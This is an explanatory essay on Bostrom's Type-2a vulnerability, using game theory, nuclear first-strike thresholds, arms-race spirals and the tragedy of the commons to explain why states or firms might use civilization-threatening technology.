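# Why states or firms might use a technology that threatens civilization: first-mover advantage and the tragedy of the commons

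## What the problem is, and the game theory needed to state it

A state or firm may have reasons to use a technology that endangers everyone, including itself. It may expect to fare better by moving before a rival does, or it may keep the benefit while bearing only a small part of the danger. In his 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this situation a Type-2a vulnerability. He defines it as a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and, under what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, have incentives to take actions that would do so.

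The powerful actors are mostly states, and perhaps a few very strong organisations of other kinds. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because harm well short of extinction would justify drastic measures to prevent it.

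The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's term for the present world order, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group on their territory from doing something illegal. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Of the three, the weakness of global governance matters most for a Type-2a vulnerability. Better policing at home does little when the state itself is the dangerous actor, and Bostrom thinks it could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda.

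Throughout this report, "using" a technology includes attacking with it, and also testing it, developing it further or deploying it, if any of those steps creates the danger. Bostrom suggests a race to build machine superintelligence as a possible real case. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

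He distinguishes three other vulnerabilities. In Type-1, mass destruction becomes so easy that individuals or small groups with unusual motives bring it about. In Type-2b, many weak actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as would happen with fossil fuels if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident. A Type-2a vulnerability can arise from a few actors with ordinary motives. A handful of leaders able to launch a nuclear first strike would be no great cause for alarm if only one in a million such leaders would choose to do so. The danger arises when the incentives would lead an ordinary leader to strike.

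### Two thought experiments

By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. This security depended largely on missile submarines, because strategists believed that no attacker could find and sink them all at the outset. In his "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom supposes instead that navies could easily track submarines, that warheads were more fragile, so that one explosion destroyed others over a wider radius, and that missile launches were very hard to detect, so that nobody could fire back on warning. Whichever side struck first would then survive relatively unscathed, or at least believe it would, and the other would perish. Even if neither side wants a war, each can see that the other has a reason to strike, which gives it a reason to strike sooner, and this spiral of fear can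 be modeled mathematically.

The strike is "safe" only compared with being attacked. Bostrom grants that fallout would reach the attacker's allies and, to some degree, its homeland, and that a worldwide depression would follow. Nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, could do far more damage, but war planners of the period largely ignored it. The argument requires only that leaders think attacking is much better than being attacked.

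The other thought experiment, "Castle Bravissimo", is named after Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test of 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom imagines a similar mistake in the calculation that Manhattan Project physicists actually made to rule out a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. In its simplest version, the story is about an accident in which the physicists overlook that the atmosphere could ignite.

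He then supposes that careful work had shown a 1 per cent probability of an ignition that would end life on Earth, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait those ten years. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk. They might have judged the test worth the danger because it would make a Nazi monopoly less likely.

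If the atmosphere had then caught fire, nobody would have intended it, but the problem would still seem to be one of incentives rather than bad luck. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for cases in which the key actors would have gone ahead even if adequately coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. His clearer example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into strange matter. In the 1 per cent case, coordinated actors would have waited, but the presence of a rival leads them to go ahead. The case therefore belongs with "safe first strike", except that the devastation is not certain.

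This test is clear in theory but hard to apply to real cases, because it depends on what rivals would have agreed to if they had been able to. Bostrom concedes that even the strange-matter example is not quite pure, because nations fund particle accelerators partly to compete for prestige.

The two stories illustrate two mechanisms. A first-mover advantage is the gain from acting before a rival, and it is the main mechanism in "safe first strike". A risk externality is the part of a danger that one actor creates but others bear. Risk externalities also drive the "tragedy of the commons", which Garrett Hardin described in 1968. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) summarizes it, each herdsman on a shared pasture keeps all the income from an extra cow while all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass, so each adds cows until the pasture fails. In "Castle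 Bravissimo", the country that tests would gain a bomb, while all living things would bear the 1 per cent risk.

The mechanisms can also work together. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have hurried because of the advantage of getting the bomb first, and the risk would have seemed acceptable to them partly because most of the people exposed to it had no say. "Safe first strike" also involves an externality, since fallout and economic collapse would reach countries outside the conflict.

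### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Bostrom's definition includes the incentives actors face, but not how strong they are or whether they outweigh the reasons for restraint. Game theory provides a way to frame that question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines it as the study of how interacting choices produce outcomes that perhaps none of the actors intended.

The game has two players, A and B. Each chooses between "use" and "hold back" without knowing the other's choice, which gives four possible outcomes. A payoff expresses how much a player values an outcome, counting everything it cares about, including safety, profit, pride and any concern for the other side. Payoffs therefore depend on attitudes as well as technology. Bostrom remarks that "safe first strike" would be a lot less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

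A strategy is dominant if it gives a player a better result than the alternative, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This makes it stable, but the outcome can still be very bad for every player.

In the three tables below, 4 marks a player's best outcome and 1 its worst. The first number in each cell is A's ranking and the second is B's. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so a 1 may be slightly worse than a 2 or may mean the end of civilization.

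The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B uses |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A uses | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by using and 3 by holding back. If B uses, A gets 2 by using and 1 by holding back. Using is dominant for A, and by symmetry for B, so both use and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. That outcome is the only Nash equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, devised the game in 1950. Its name, the prisoner's dilemma, comes from a later story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing, whether or not the other confesses.

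The assurance game, also called the stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B uses |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A uses | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the top two payoffs have switched places, so each player now prefers joint restraint to exploiting a rival that holds back. Being the only one to hold back is still the worst outcome, so a player that expects the other to use the technology will use it as well. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both use the technology. The alternative name, the stag hunt, comes from a fable of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can desert to chase a rabbit.

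Two players who both want the better equilibrium can still fail to reach it. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) gave several ordinary reasons why a hunter might expect another to abandon the stag, even though sharing it is the other's first choice. The other may not understand the situation, may lack self-control, or may distrust a third member of the party. Voicing such a suspicion makes desertion more likely, because the hunter who hears it has more reason to expect others to desert and so to desert himself. How much trust the players need depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, and waiting alone for the stag is worth nothing. Hunting stag then has the higher expected payoff only if a hunter is more than 75 per cent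 sure that his partner will do the same.

Chicken:

| | B holds back | B uses |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A uses | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Here the worst outcome is that both players use the technology. Each player does best to choose the opposite of what it is sure its rival will choose, so neither choice is dominant, and each of the two equilibria has one user and one abstainer. A player can therefore gain by committing visibly. If A shows that it will certainly use the technology, B does best to hold back. But if both commit at the same moment, both use it.

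### Why it matters which game is being played

In an assurance game, promises and information may be enough to get both sides to hold back. If A promises to hold back and B believes it, B's best reply is to hold back too, and A then has no reason to break its promise. Inspections that let each side see the other's restraint have the same effect. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a promise changes nothing, because the player who makes it gains by breaking it and the other player knows that.

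Something else has to change there, such as the payoffs. Jervis lists what makes cooperation more likely: larger gains from joint restraint, smaller losses from being exploited, smaller gains from exploiting, greater losses when both defect, and any reason for each side to expect restraint from the other. He thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest of these forces. This fear was central to the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates believed such a lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

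The other possibility is repetition. When play continues indefinitely, a player can answer a defection by defecting in the next round, and the prospect of losing future cooperation may outweigh the immediate gain. Jervis notes that one can then analyse a prisoner's dilemma much like a stag hunt. This remedy does not work when a single use prevents any response, as when a disarming first strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate or a burning atmosphere leaves no one alive to do so. Repetition helps more when "use" consists of many smaller steps, such as successive tests or product releases, that a rival can observe and answer.

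The same technology can produce different games. Bostrom observes that a nuclear first strike appeals to states mainly because it would relieve their fear of suffering one. Two states moved only by that fear would prefer peace to a successful attack, so they are in an assurance game, and reliable reassurance could keep them from attacking. He then imagines that a large nuclear assault also brought great economic gains, for instance because a new manufacturing technology had made land and raw materials more valuable. If the gains were large enough for each state to prefer a successful attack to peace, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would no longer help.

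"Castle Bravissimo" can fall on either side of the same line, as simple arithmetic shows. Bostrom gives no payoffs, so let each side's payoff be zero if neither side has the bomb or both do. Let *M* be the value of a monopoly to the side that has it, *N* the loss to the side without it, and *L* the loss if the atmosphere ignites. The 1 per cent chance of ignition reflects uncertainty about a fact of physics. Either any such explosion would ignite the atmosphere or none would, so a second test adds no danger to the first.

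Suppose A is certain that B will test. The danger then exists whatever A does, and A loses an expected 0.99*N* by holding back, so A does better to test, however large *L* is (leaving aside the value of a delay). Now suppose A is certain that B will hold back. Testing then brings A an expected 0.99*M* − 0.01*L*, which is positive only if *L* is less than 99 times *M*. If it is, testing is the dominant strategy, and two such players are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *L* is more than 99 times *M*, each player prefers to wait if the other waits, and they are in an assurance game.

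A may still test even if it cares a great deal about avoiding the end of the world. If *M* and *N* are equal and *L* is 200 times as large, A will test once it thinks the chance that B will test is just over 50 per cent. If *L* is 1,000 times as large, A will test once it thinks that chance is a little over 90 per cent.

Real cases are seldom this simple. Jervis points out that even when every state most prefers joint restraint, today's leaders cannot bind their successors, and a rival content with the present order may later become dissatisfied with it. Some conflicts also fit none of these three games. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that scholars apply them too readily. In the game called deadlock, at least one side prefers that both use the technology rather than that both hold back. No agreement on joint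 restraint can then benefit both sides, and neither promises nor repetition will produce one. In harmony, the opposite extreme, nobody gains by defecting, so self-interest is enough to explain restraint. Oye advises analysts who see two powers racing to consider deadlock before asking why they failed to cooperate.

Governments can have the same trouble working out their own position. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. The author ranked three outcomes. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. He favoured building the railway, but never mentioned the case in which neither country built.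 Without knowing how Britain ranked that outcome, nobody could say whether it was in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game that an understanding with Russia might have settled.

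## Theory: why fear of attack can make attacking first rational

A state in an assurance game prefers peace to a successful surprise attack, so it has no reason to strike unless it thinks its rival may. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked whether this fear alone could start a war. He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He noted that two business partners face the same problem when each suspects the other of planning to run off with their joint funds.

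### The threshold for striking first

How much a state must fear attack before striking first is rational depends on its loss in each outcome. Peace is the baseline, with a loss of 0. Let *a* be the loss to a state that strikes while its rival holds back, *b* the loss to the state that suffers that strike, and *c* the loss to each if both strike. Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will attack.

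If the state strikes, its expected loss is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*. If it waits, its expected loss is *pb*. Striking is better when the former is smaller than the latter, which happens when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

as long as *a* + *b* is greater than *c*.

Suppose that *a* is 10, *b* is 100 and *c* is 60. The threshold is then 10/50, or 20 per cent. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 10 per cent expects to lose 10 by waiting and 15 by striking, and so waits. At 30 per cent, the leader expects to lose 30 by waiting and 25 by striking, and so does better to strike. This is true even though the leader prefers peace to a successful attack and thinks the rival will probably stay at peace.

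Schelling's general formula compares the losses from two mistakes. The loss from attacking a rival who would have held back is *a*. The loss from waiting when the rival does attack is *b* − *c*, the extra damage from not striking first. Striking first is better once the odds of an attack exceed the ratio of *a* to *b* − *c*. In the example that ratio is 10 to 40, or odds of one to four, which is a 20 per cent chance of attack.

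Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called the threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), a paper about the American and Soviet nuclear forces. He assumed that a state which decides to strike will strike first, whatever its rival has planned. In that case *c* equals *a*, and the threshold is *a*/*b*, or 10 per cent with the figures above. Ellsberg worried about low thresholds because every warning system occasionally produces ambiguous signs of attack, and with a low enough threshold, a strike could be a rational response to one of them.

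### Why weapons that survive an attack raise the threshold

Now suppose each side has a secure second-strike capability. A state that strikes first will suffer heavy retaliation, so *a* rises to 80. Let *b* stay at 100 and *c* rise to 95. The threshold is then 80/85, or about 94 per cent. Striking first still has an advantage, since the attacker loses 80 and the victim 100, but a leader would have to be almost certain that the other side would attack before striking first was worthwhile.

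Attacking a peaceful rival now has a much lower payoff, and the payoff from waiting for a hostile one is only 5 lower than from striking, compared with 40 lower before. Either change alone would have raised the threshold from 20 to about 67 per cent.

Schelling compared vulnerable forces to the revolvers of the Old West, with which either man could kill the other but it was not certain that both would die. If both men could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain much by drawing first. The number of weapons can therefore be a poor guide to the danger. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers safe from attack might be worth as much as 2,000 with a one-in-ten chance of surviving. He also concluded that weapons able only to kill people are more defensive than weapons able to destroy missiles and bombers, because only the second kind gives its owner a reason to attack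 first.

A state can even gain by giving up its own ability to achieve surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they cannot do business. By the same reasoning, a state that plans no surprise attack should let its rival see that. However, *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) found that deterrence in a laboratory game was stronger when players could not observe each other's weapons.

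Ellsberg used the threshold to examine a proposal to put intermediate-range missiles in Europe on fixed, unprotected launchers that were slow to fire. The missiles would have done little to deter a well-planned Soviet strike, because Soviet missiles and bombers could have destroyed them without warning. But in an American first strike, they would have greatly increased the harm to the Soviet Union. The deployment would therefore have raised *b* for the Soviet Union and left *a* almost unchanged. On Ellsberg's formula, doubling *b* halves the threshold. The missiles would also have given the United States more to gain by striking first, so Soviet leaders might have thought an American attack more likely just when a lower likelihood was enough to make them strike.

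### When attack pays in itself

All this assumes that *a* is positive, so that a successful attack is worse than peace. If conquest brings large gains, *a* may be negative. Suppose *a* is −10, with *b* at 100 and *c* at 60 as in the first example. A state certain that its rival will hold back now gains 10 by attacking. If it is certain that its rival will attack, it loses 60 by attacking and 100 by waiting. Attacking is better at every value of *p*, so the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both lose 60.

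Making surprise less reliable can still help. Suppose that whenever a surprise attack fails, the result is the same as if both had struck. If the chance of success is *Q*, the attacker's expected loss against a peaceful rival is −10*Q* + 60(1 − *Q*). This is positive when *Q* is below about 86 per cent, which makes peace more attractive than attacking a rival that means to hold back. A one-in-six chance that the victim would detect the attack in time is therefore enough to return the states to an assurance game. Schelling made the same point in general terms, and it gives a state a further reason to want its enemy to have good warning.

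Fear of attack can also make a state back down. If mutual attack is the worst outcome, as in the game of chicken, a state that expects its rival to attack does better to give way. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) studies a bargaining game in which aggression by one side encourages aggression by the other when the losses from conflict are small and the first-mover advantage is large, and discourages it otherwise.

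### How small doubts can grow

Schelling's first attempt to show that calculating players' fears of attack magnify each other, as seems natural, produced no such "multiplier". He gave each side a known probability of attacking when it ought not to, whether through irrationality, a mistake about its true preferences or an accident. In his numerical example, a side should strike first if the other's probability exceeds 50 per cent. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, both choose to hold back, and the chance remains 20 per cent. If one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other must strike in self-defence, and the more erratic side, foreseeing this, strikes as well. The outcome is either a deliberate war or no addition to the original danger. When both players know the probabilities, the chain of "he thinks that I think" does not magnify their fear.

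He got a gradual spiral by adding an imperfect warning system. Such a system may miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. For a given budget, operators who want to miss fewer attacks must accept more false alarms. A government that grows more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Both end up less safe than if they had agreed to wait for clearer signs. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, because the standard of evidence depends partly on how leaders will act in a future emergency, which inspectors cannot see.

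Uncertainty about what a rival wants can also produce a spiral. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) analysed two states that simultaneously decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each state knows its own cost of arming, including political and moral costs, but not its rival's. A state gains a little if it alone arms and loses a lot if only its rival does.

The following numbers meet their conditions. The gain from arming alone is 1, the loss from being the only unarmed state is 100, and the cost of arming is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 80. A state with a cost below 1 will arm whatever its rival does, and a given rival has only a 1.25 per cent chance of being such a state. But a 1.25 per cent chance of losing 100 is enough to make states with costs of up to about 2.2 arm too. This raises the chance that a rival will arm to 2.8 per cent, which leads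 states with slightly higher costs to arm. Repeating this reasoning raises the chance to 4.7, 7.1 and 10 per cent, and after about fourteen steps it reaches 100. All this reasoning takes place before anyone acts. Every state arms, even though almost 99 per cent of possible states would most like nobody to arm.

This happens because there is always another state slightly more reluctant than the last. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" is that, for every cost *k*, the share of possible rivals with a cost of *k* or less must be at least *k* divided by the loss from being the only unarmed state. If low costs are rare, the contagion stops. Suppose that 1.25 per cent of rivals were aggressive, as before, but all the others had costs between 60 and 80. Even the least reluctant of these others would arm only if it thought its rival about 60 per cent likely to arm, so the few aggressive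 states could not start a chain. The spiral therefore depends on how costs vary among possible rivals, as well as on how many of them are aggressive.

Talk can break the spiral in this model, even though the messages are not binding. In one equilibrium, the most aggressive and the most peaceful states send a conciliatory message, while those in between send a hostile one. If the messages differ, both sides arm. If both are hostile, neither arms, because only states willing to match a rival's restraint send that message. If both are conciliatory, the peaceful states do not arm, accepting the risk that the other state is lying. When aggressive types are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls close to zero. Baliga and Sjöström say the decision to arm can be read as a decision to attack, but they do not extend their result about talk to cases where leaders see a large first-mover advantage,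 because the game is then more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. They also do not think talk can solve a problem caused by faulty warning systems.

### Why more weapons can calm or unsettle a crisis

Peace can be fragile even when both sides have very good information. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two groups that choose in each period between peace and a surprise attack. If both know exactly what peace is worth, peace can last if neither gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, a gain the paper calls the predatory motive. In the notation used above, peace requires only that *a* is not negative.

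They then supposed that each group makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. Neither can be quite sure what the other will do, so the harm it would suffer in a surprise attack starts to matter. This is the preemptive motive, equal to *b* − *c*. For two equally armed groups, peace survives only if *a* is greater than *b* − *c*, which means the threshold must be above 50 per cent. This condition still applies as the estimates become more accurate. In the first worked example, where the threshold is 20 per cent, even a tiny difference between the two sides' estimates would rule out peace, but peace would hold with secure retaliation.

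More destructive weapons reduce the predatory motive, because even a successful attacker suffers more. They may also increase the preemptive motive, because the victim of a surprise attack suffers more too. The net effect can go either way, as these invented figures show:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light weapons | 20 | 30 | 22 | 71% |
| Heavier weapons that can disarm a rival | 25 | 70 | 35 | 42% |
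| Very destructive weapons that survive attack | 80 | 100 | 95 | 94% |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that nuclear weapons are usually calming and that semi-automatic guns in civil wars may be unsettling. They also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace. The stronger side has little to fear, and the weaker side has little to gain by striking first, though the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. These results follow from assumed payoffs. Whether a real weapon is calming or unsettling depends largely on whether an attacker could destroy it before its owner used it.

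### Preemptive war, preventive war and promises

The threshold describes preemptive attack, the response to an attack that a state thinks is imminent. Jervis, whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, explained the outbreak of war in 1914 this way, since each continental power believed that striking first would bring a major advantage. A preventive attack responds to what a rival will be able to do later, even if the rival has no present intention of attacking. Thucydides gave this kind of explanation for the Peloponnesian War, which he blamed on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

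Either kind of war raises the question of why the two sides do not make a deal, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, put the puzzle in terms of the Coase theorem, which says that rational people who bargain freely will reach the outcome with the greatest total benefit. War is seldom that outcome, but the theorem assumes that the parties can make any side payment they like and that neither has private information. Chassang and Padro i Miquel credit the political scientist James Fearon with showing in 1995 that rational states that can bargain will go to war only if there is private information, a prize they cannot divide, or a commitment problem, which means that at least one side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal.

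In a preemptive crisis, states need to promise not to strike first, and two states in an assurance game will keep that promise if they trust each other. The problem is harder when a rival is growing stronger. For example, states A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. A war costs each of them 10, and the winner keeps the territory from then on. A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but a 10 per cent chance next year.

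If A fights now, it can expect 140 from the territory less 10 for the war, or 130. If it keeps the peace, B can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year B could expect 90 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it will not accept less than 80, which leaves A at most 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to A, so A attacks. B expects only 50 from a war this year, so both would prefer a deal that gave A 140 over the two years and B 60. But B would have to hand over 40 next year, when it will be strong enough to refuse, so A has little reason to rely on B's promise even if B is sincere today.

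Reassuring A about B's intentions does not solve this problem, because A fears what B might choose to do later. A smaller or slower change in strength would help. If A expected to have a 40 per cent chance of winning next year, B could expect to get only 50 by fighting then, so a peace that gave A up to 150 would be possible.

### A technology that gives lasting dominance

The incentive to attack is much stronger if B is about to acquire a technology that will make it permanently unbeatable. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for ten years, and A has no chance of winning a war after the first year. Once dominant, B can take everything at a cost of 10, so it will concede at most 10 in total over the remaining nine years. At best, then, peace gives A 100 in the first year and 10 after that, or 110 in all, while victory now is worth 1,000. A does better to attack even if its chance of winning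 is only one in eight.

B can see this too, so it has reason to hide its progress and finish quickly. It may also consider disabling A's forces before A acts, in which case A's

preventive motive has given B a motive for preemption. If A cannot tell how close B is to success, it has to act on a guess about how long it can safely wait, and B's secrecy may make that time seem shorter.

The example also shows what would weaken A's incentive to attack. Suppose A keeps a retaliatory force that the new technology cannot disarm, so that a later war would cost B 500. B might then concede as much as 500 to avoid war. The best available peace would be worth 600 to A, and attacking would be sure to beat that only if A had a better than 61 per cent chance of victory. Secure retaliation therefore reduces the preventive motive as well as the preemptive one, as long as it survives the new technology. Another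 remedy is an arrangement that binds B once it is strong. The two sides would have to set it up while B still needs A's agreement, which fits Bostrom's advice that states should use times of relative peace to build stronger means of settling disputes.

### Whether a first-strike advantage is enough to cause war

A state in a crisis can usually back down instead of striking or waiting. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, argued that the usual reasoning about crises overemphasizes the advantage of going first. He accepted that a first strike might look like the least bad choice to a state that thought war likely enough. But he found a large class of games in which there is an advantage to striking first and the probability of nuclear war is still zero. Four general conditions are enough to guarantee this.

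The worked examples, though much simpler than Powell's games, can show why the option of backing down matters. Suppose a state can end a crisis by making a concession, at a loss of *s*. In the example with the 20 per cent threshold, a state exactly at the threshold expects to lose 20 whether it strikes or waits. If *s* is less than 20, striking is never its best choice. It waits when its fear of attack is low and concedes when its fear is higher. If *s* is 30, the state strikes when it puts the chance of attack between 20 and 40 per cent, and concedes when the chance is above 40. With secure retaliation, conceding is better than striking whenever *s* is less than about 94. Very few political disputes are worth that much on a scale where 100 is the loss from suffering a nuclear first strike.

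Powell thus showed that a first-strike advantage is not sufficient for war, but in his account it is one of several interacting factors that affect stability. His conditions guarantee stability when they are met, but a crisis that fails to meet them may or may not lead to war. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell 2009), a chapter on the same class of games, drops the assumption that there are only two nuclear powers. With *M* powers, a crisis is completely stable if the likelihood of war needed to justify a first strike is greater than (*M* − 1)/*M*. This threshold is two-thirds for three powers and three-quarters for four, so stability becomes harder to guarantee as more states acquire the weapon.

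Backing down protects a state only if it ends the danger. Schelling pointed out that retreat may leave a state militarily exposed for a time, which can make both sides unwilling to back down first. He also doubted that governments decide in the orderly way that a game model requires, because in a crisis the decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies are complete and what an officer with delegated authority chooses to do. Ellsberg likewise thought that deterrence could fail through misjudged estimates, sudden changes in the payoffs, impulsive leaders or unauthorised action by subordinates, even when a calculation showed that neither side should attack.

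When the threshold is low, a small error can be enough to cause a strike, as in the case of a false alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. A leader who thought an attack 1 per cent likely before the alarm should think it 17 per cent likely afterwards, just below the threshold of 20 per cent. A leader who started at 2 per cent should think it 29 per cent likely, and would strike. With only minutes to decide, neither leader can check the estimate or negotiate a concession.

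If both sides could still retaliate after being attacked, the same alarm would justify a strike only for a leader who had already thought an attack about 45 per cent likely. Leaders can also wait for better evidence, since they will still be able to retaliate if the alarm proves real. Their ability to retaliate depends on communications as well as weapons. Hermann, writing about crisis stability between the United States and the Soviet Union, reported that specialists generally agreed both countries would be safer if their command systems could also survive an attack.

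## Theory: when each user bears only part of a shared danger

Owners of a technology can be tempted to use it even when no rival threatens them and moving first brings no advantage, if each keeps all the benefit and bears only part of the danger. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) used the example of an overgrazed pasture to make this point about population growth. He thought technology would not solve the problem, and that people would have to accept "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" and give up the freedom to have as many children as they liked.

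An extra cow does a small but certain amount of damage to a shared pasture, while a dangerous technology may do no damage most of the time but occasionally cause a disaster. The shared resource its users deplete is their safety.

### A shared chance of catastrophe

Suppose that *n* actors each have the technology. An actor that uses it gains *B* and creates a probability *q* of a disaster in which every actor would lose *L*. If the risks are small and independent, using the technology adds about *qL* to the actor's own expected loss, so the actor benefits whenever *B* is greater than *qL*. It adds about *nqL* to the group's total expected loss, so the group is worse off whenever *B* is less than *nqL*. When *B* is between *qL* and *nqL*, each actor does better by using the technology, but if they all use it, they all end up worse off.

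Suppose ten states face this choice, with *B* at 2, *q* at 1 per cent and *L* at 100. A state that uses the technology gains 2 and adds 1 to its own expected loss, for a net gain of 1, while the other nine lose 1 each. If all ten use it, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Each state then gains 2 but has an expected loss of about 9.6, which is worse than the zero it would get if all held back. Even a state that foresees this does better by using the technology, because holding back while the other nine go ahead would give up 2 and reduce its expected loss by only about 0.9. Use is therefore the dominant strategy, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

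If *L* is large enough to count as civilizational devastation, this is a Type-2a vulnerability, though the harm is probable rather than certain. It is not Type-2b, because any one of the ten states might cause the disaster alone.

Experience may not correct the mistake. Herders can see the grass getting thinner, but in this example, if all ten states use the technology, there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong and each ends up with its gain of 2 and a clean safety record.

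A modest concern for others would change the result. If each state counted another's loss as more than a ninth of its own, the harm from use would seem to it greater than 2, and it would hold back. With *B* at 5, it would have to count another's loss as more than four-ninths of its own. Bostrom considers a related Type-2b case with billions of users, in which a private action saves each person some share of their annual income but would devastate civilization if half of humanity took it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people, which would fit with how little most people give to global charity. Doubling people's altruism would avert disaster only in a narrow band of cases, such as those where the saving is between 1 and 2 per cent. He has more hope of changing the attitudes of a few powerful states, though he expects that to be difficult too.

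### When the users are great powers

A serious objection to treating a rivalry between two superpowers as a tragedy of the commons is that great powers are few, and each would suffer much of the harm from a worldwide disaster. With two actors instead of ten, the range of benefits that leads to a tragedy shrinks from between *qL* and 10*qL* to between *qL* and 2*qL*, or from 1–10 to 1–2 in the example. If *B* is below 1, each power holds back for its own sake, and if *B* is above 2, both come out ahead even when both use the technology. The harm within the range is also smaller. With *B* at 1.5, two powers that both go ahead face a 2 per cent chance of disaster, and each is about 0.5 worse off than if both had held back, whereas the ten states were each 7.6 worse off.

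However, this calculation leaves out everyone who bears the danger without having the technology. Suppose a disaster would cause losses of 100 for each of the two powers and 800 for the rest of the world. If *B* is 3 and both powers go ahead, each expects to gain about 1 on balance, while the rest of the world expects to lose about 16. The powers face no dilemma, because both do better than if neither had gone ahead, so they have no reason to sign a treaty with each other.

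The lower limit is also less reliable than it looks, because each power compares the benefit with its own estimate of the risk. If *B* is 0.5 and the true risk is 1 per cent, using the technology is a mistake, but a power that estimated the risk at 0.4 per cent would use it. Such differences are likely for rare disasters. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that there is little data on such events, so estimates depend heavily on the choice of model, and different actors reach very different conclusions.

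The people who decide may have different stakes from the country they govern. Bostrom gives the mild example of officials who fund particle accelerators, who may care more than the public about satisfying scientific curiosity and less about keeping risks low. The gap can be wider for a political leader. If he expects to lose office by holding back, he will accept a 1 per cent risk of disaster as long as staying in office matters to him more than a hundredth as much as avoiding the disaster. At the extreme, Bostrom imagines regimes that would kill much of their own populations to keep power. Today this would usually be self-defeating, because it would provoke revolts and wreck the economy. Automated police and robot workers could remove those restraints, but in many cases they would also give a ruler less reason to kill.

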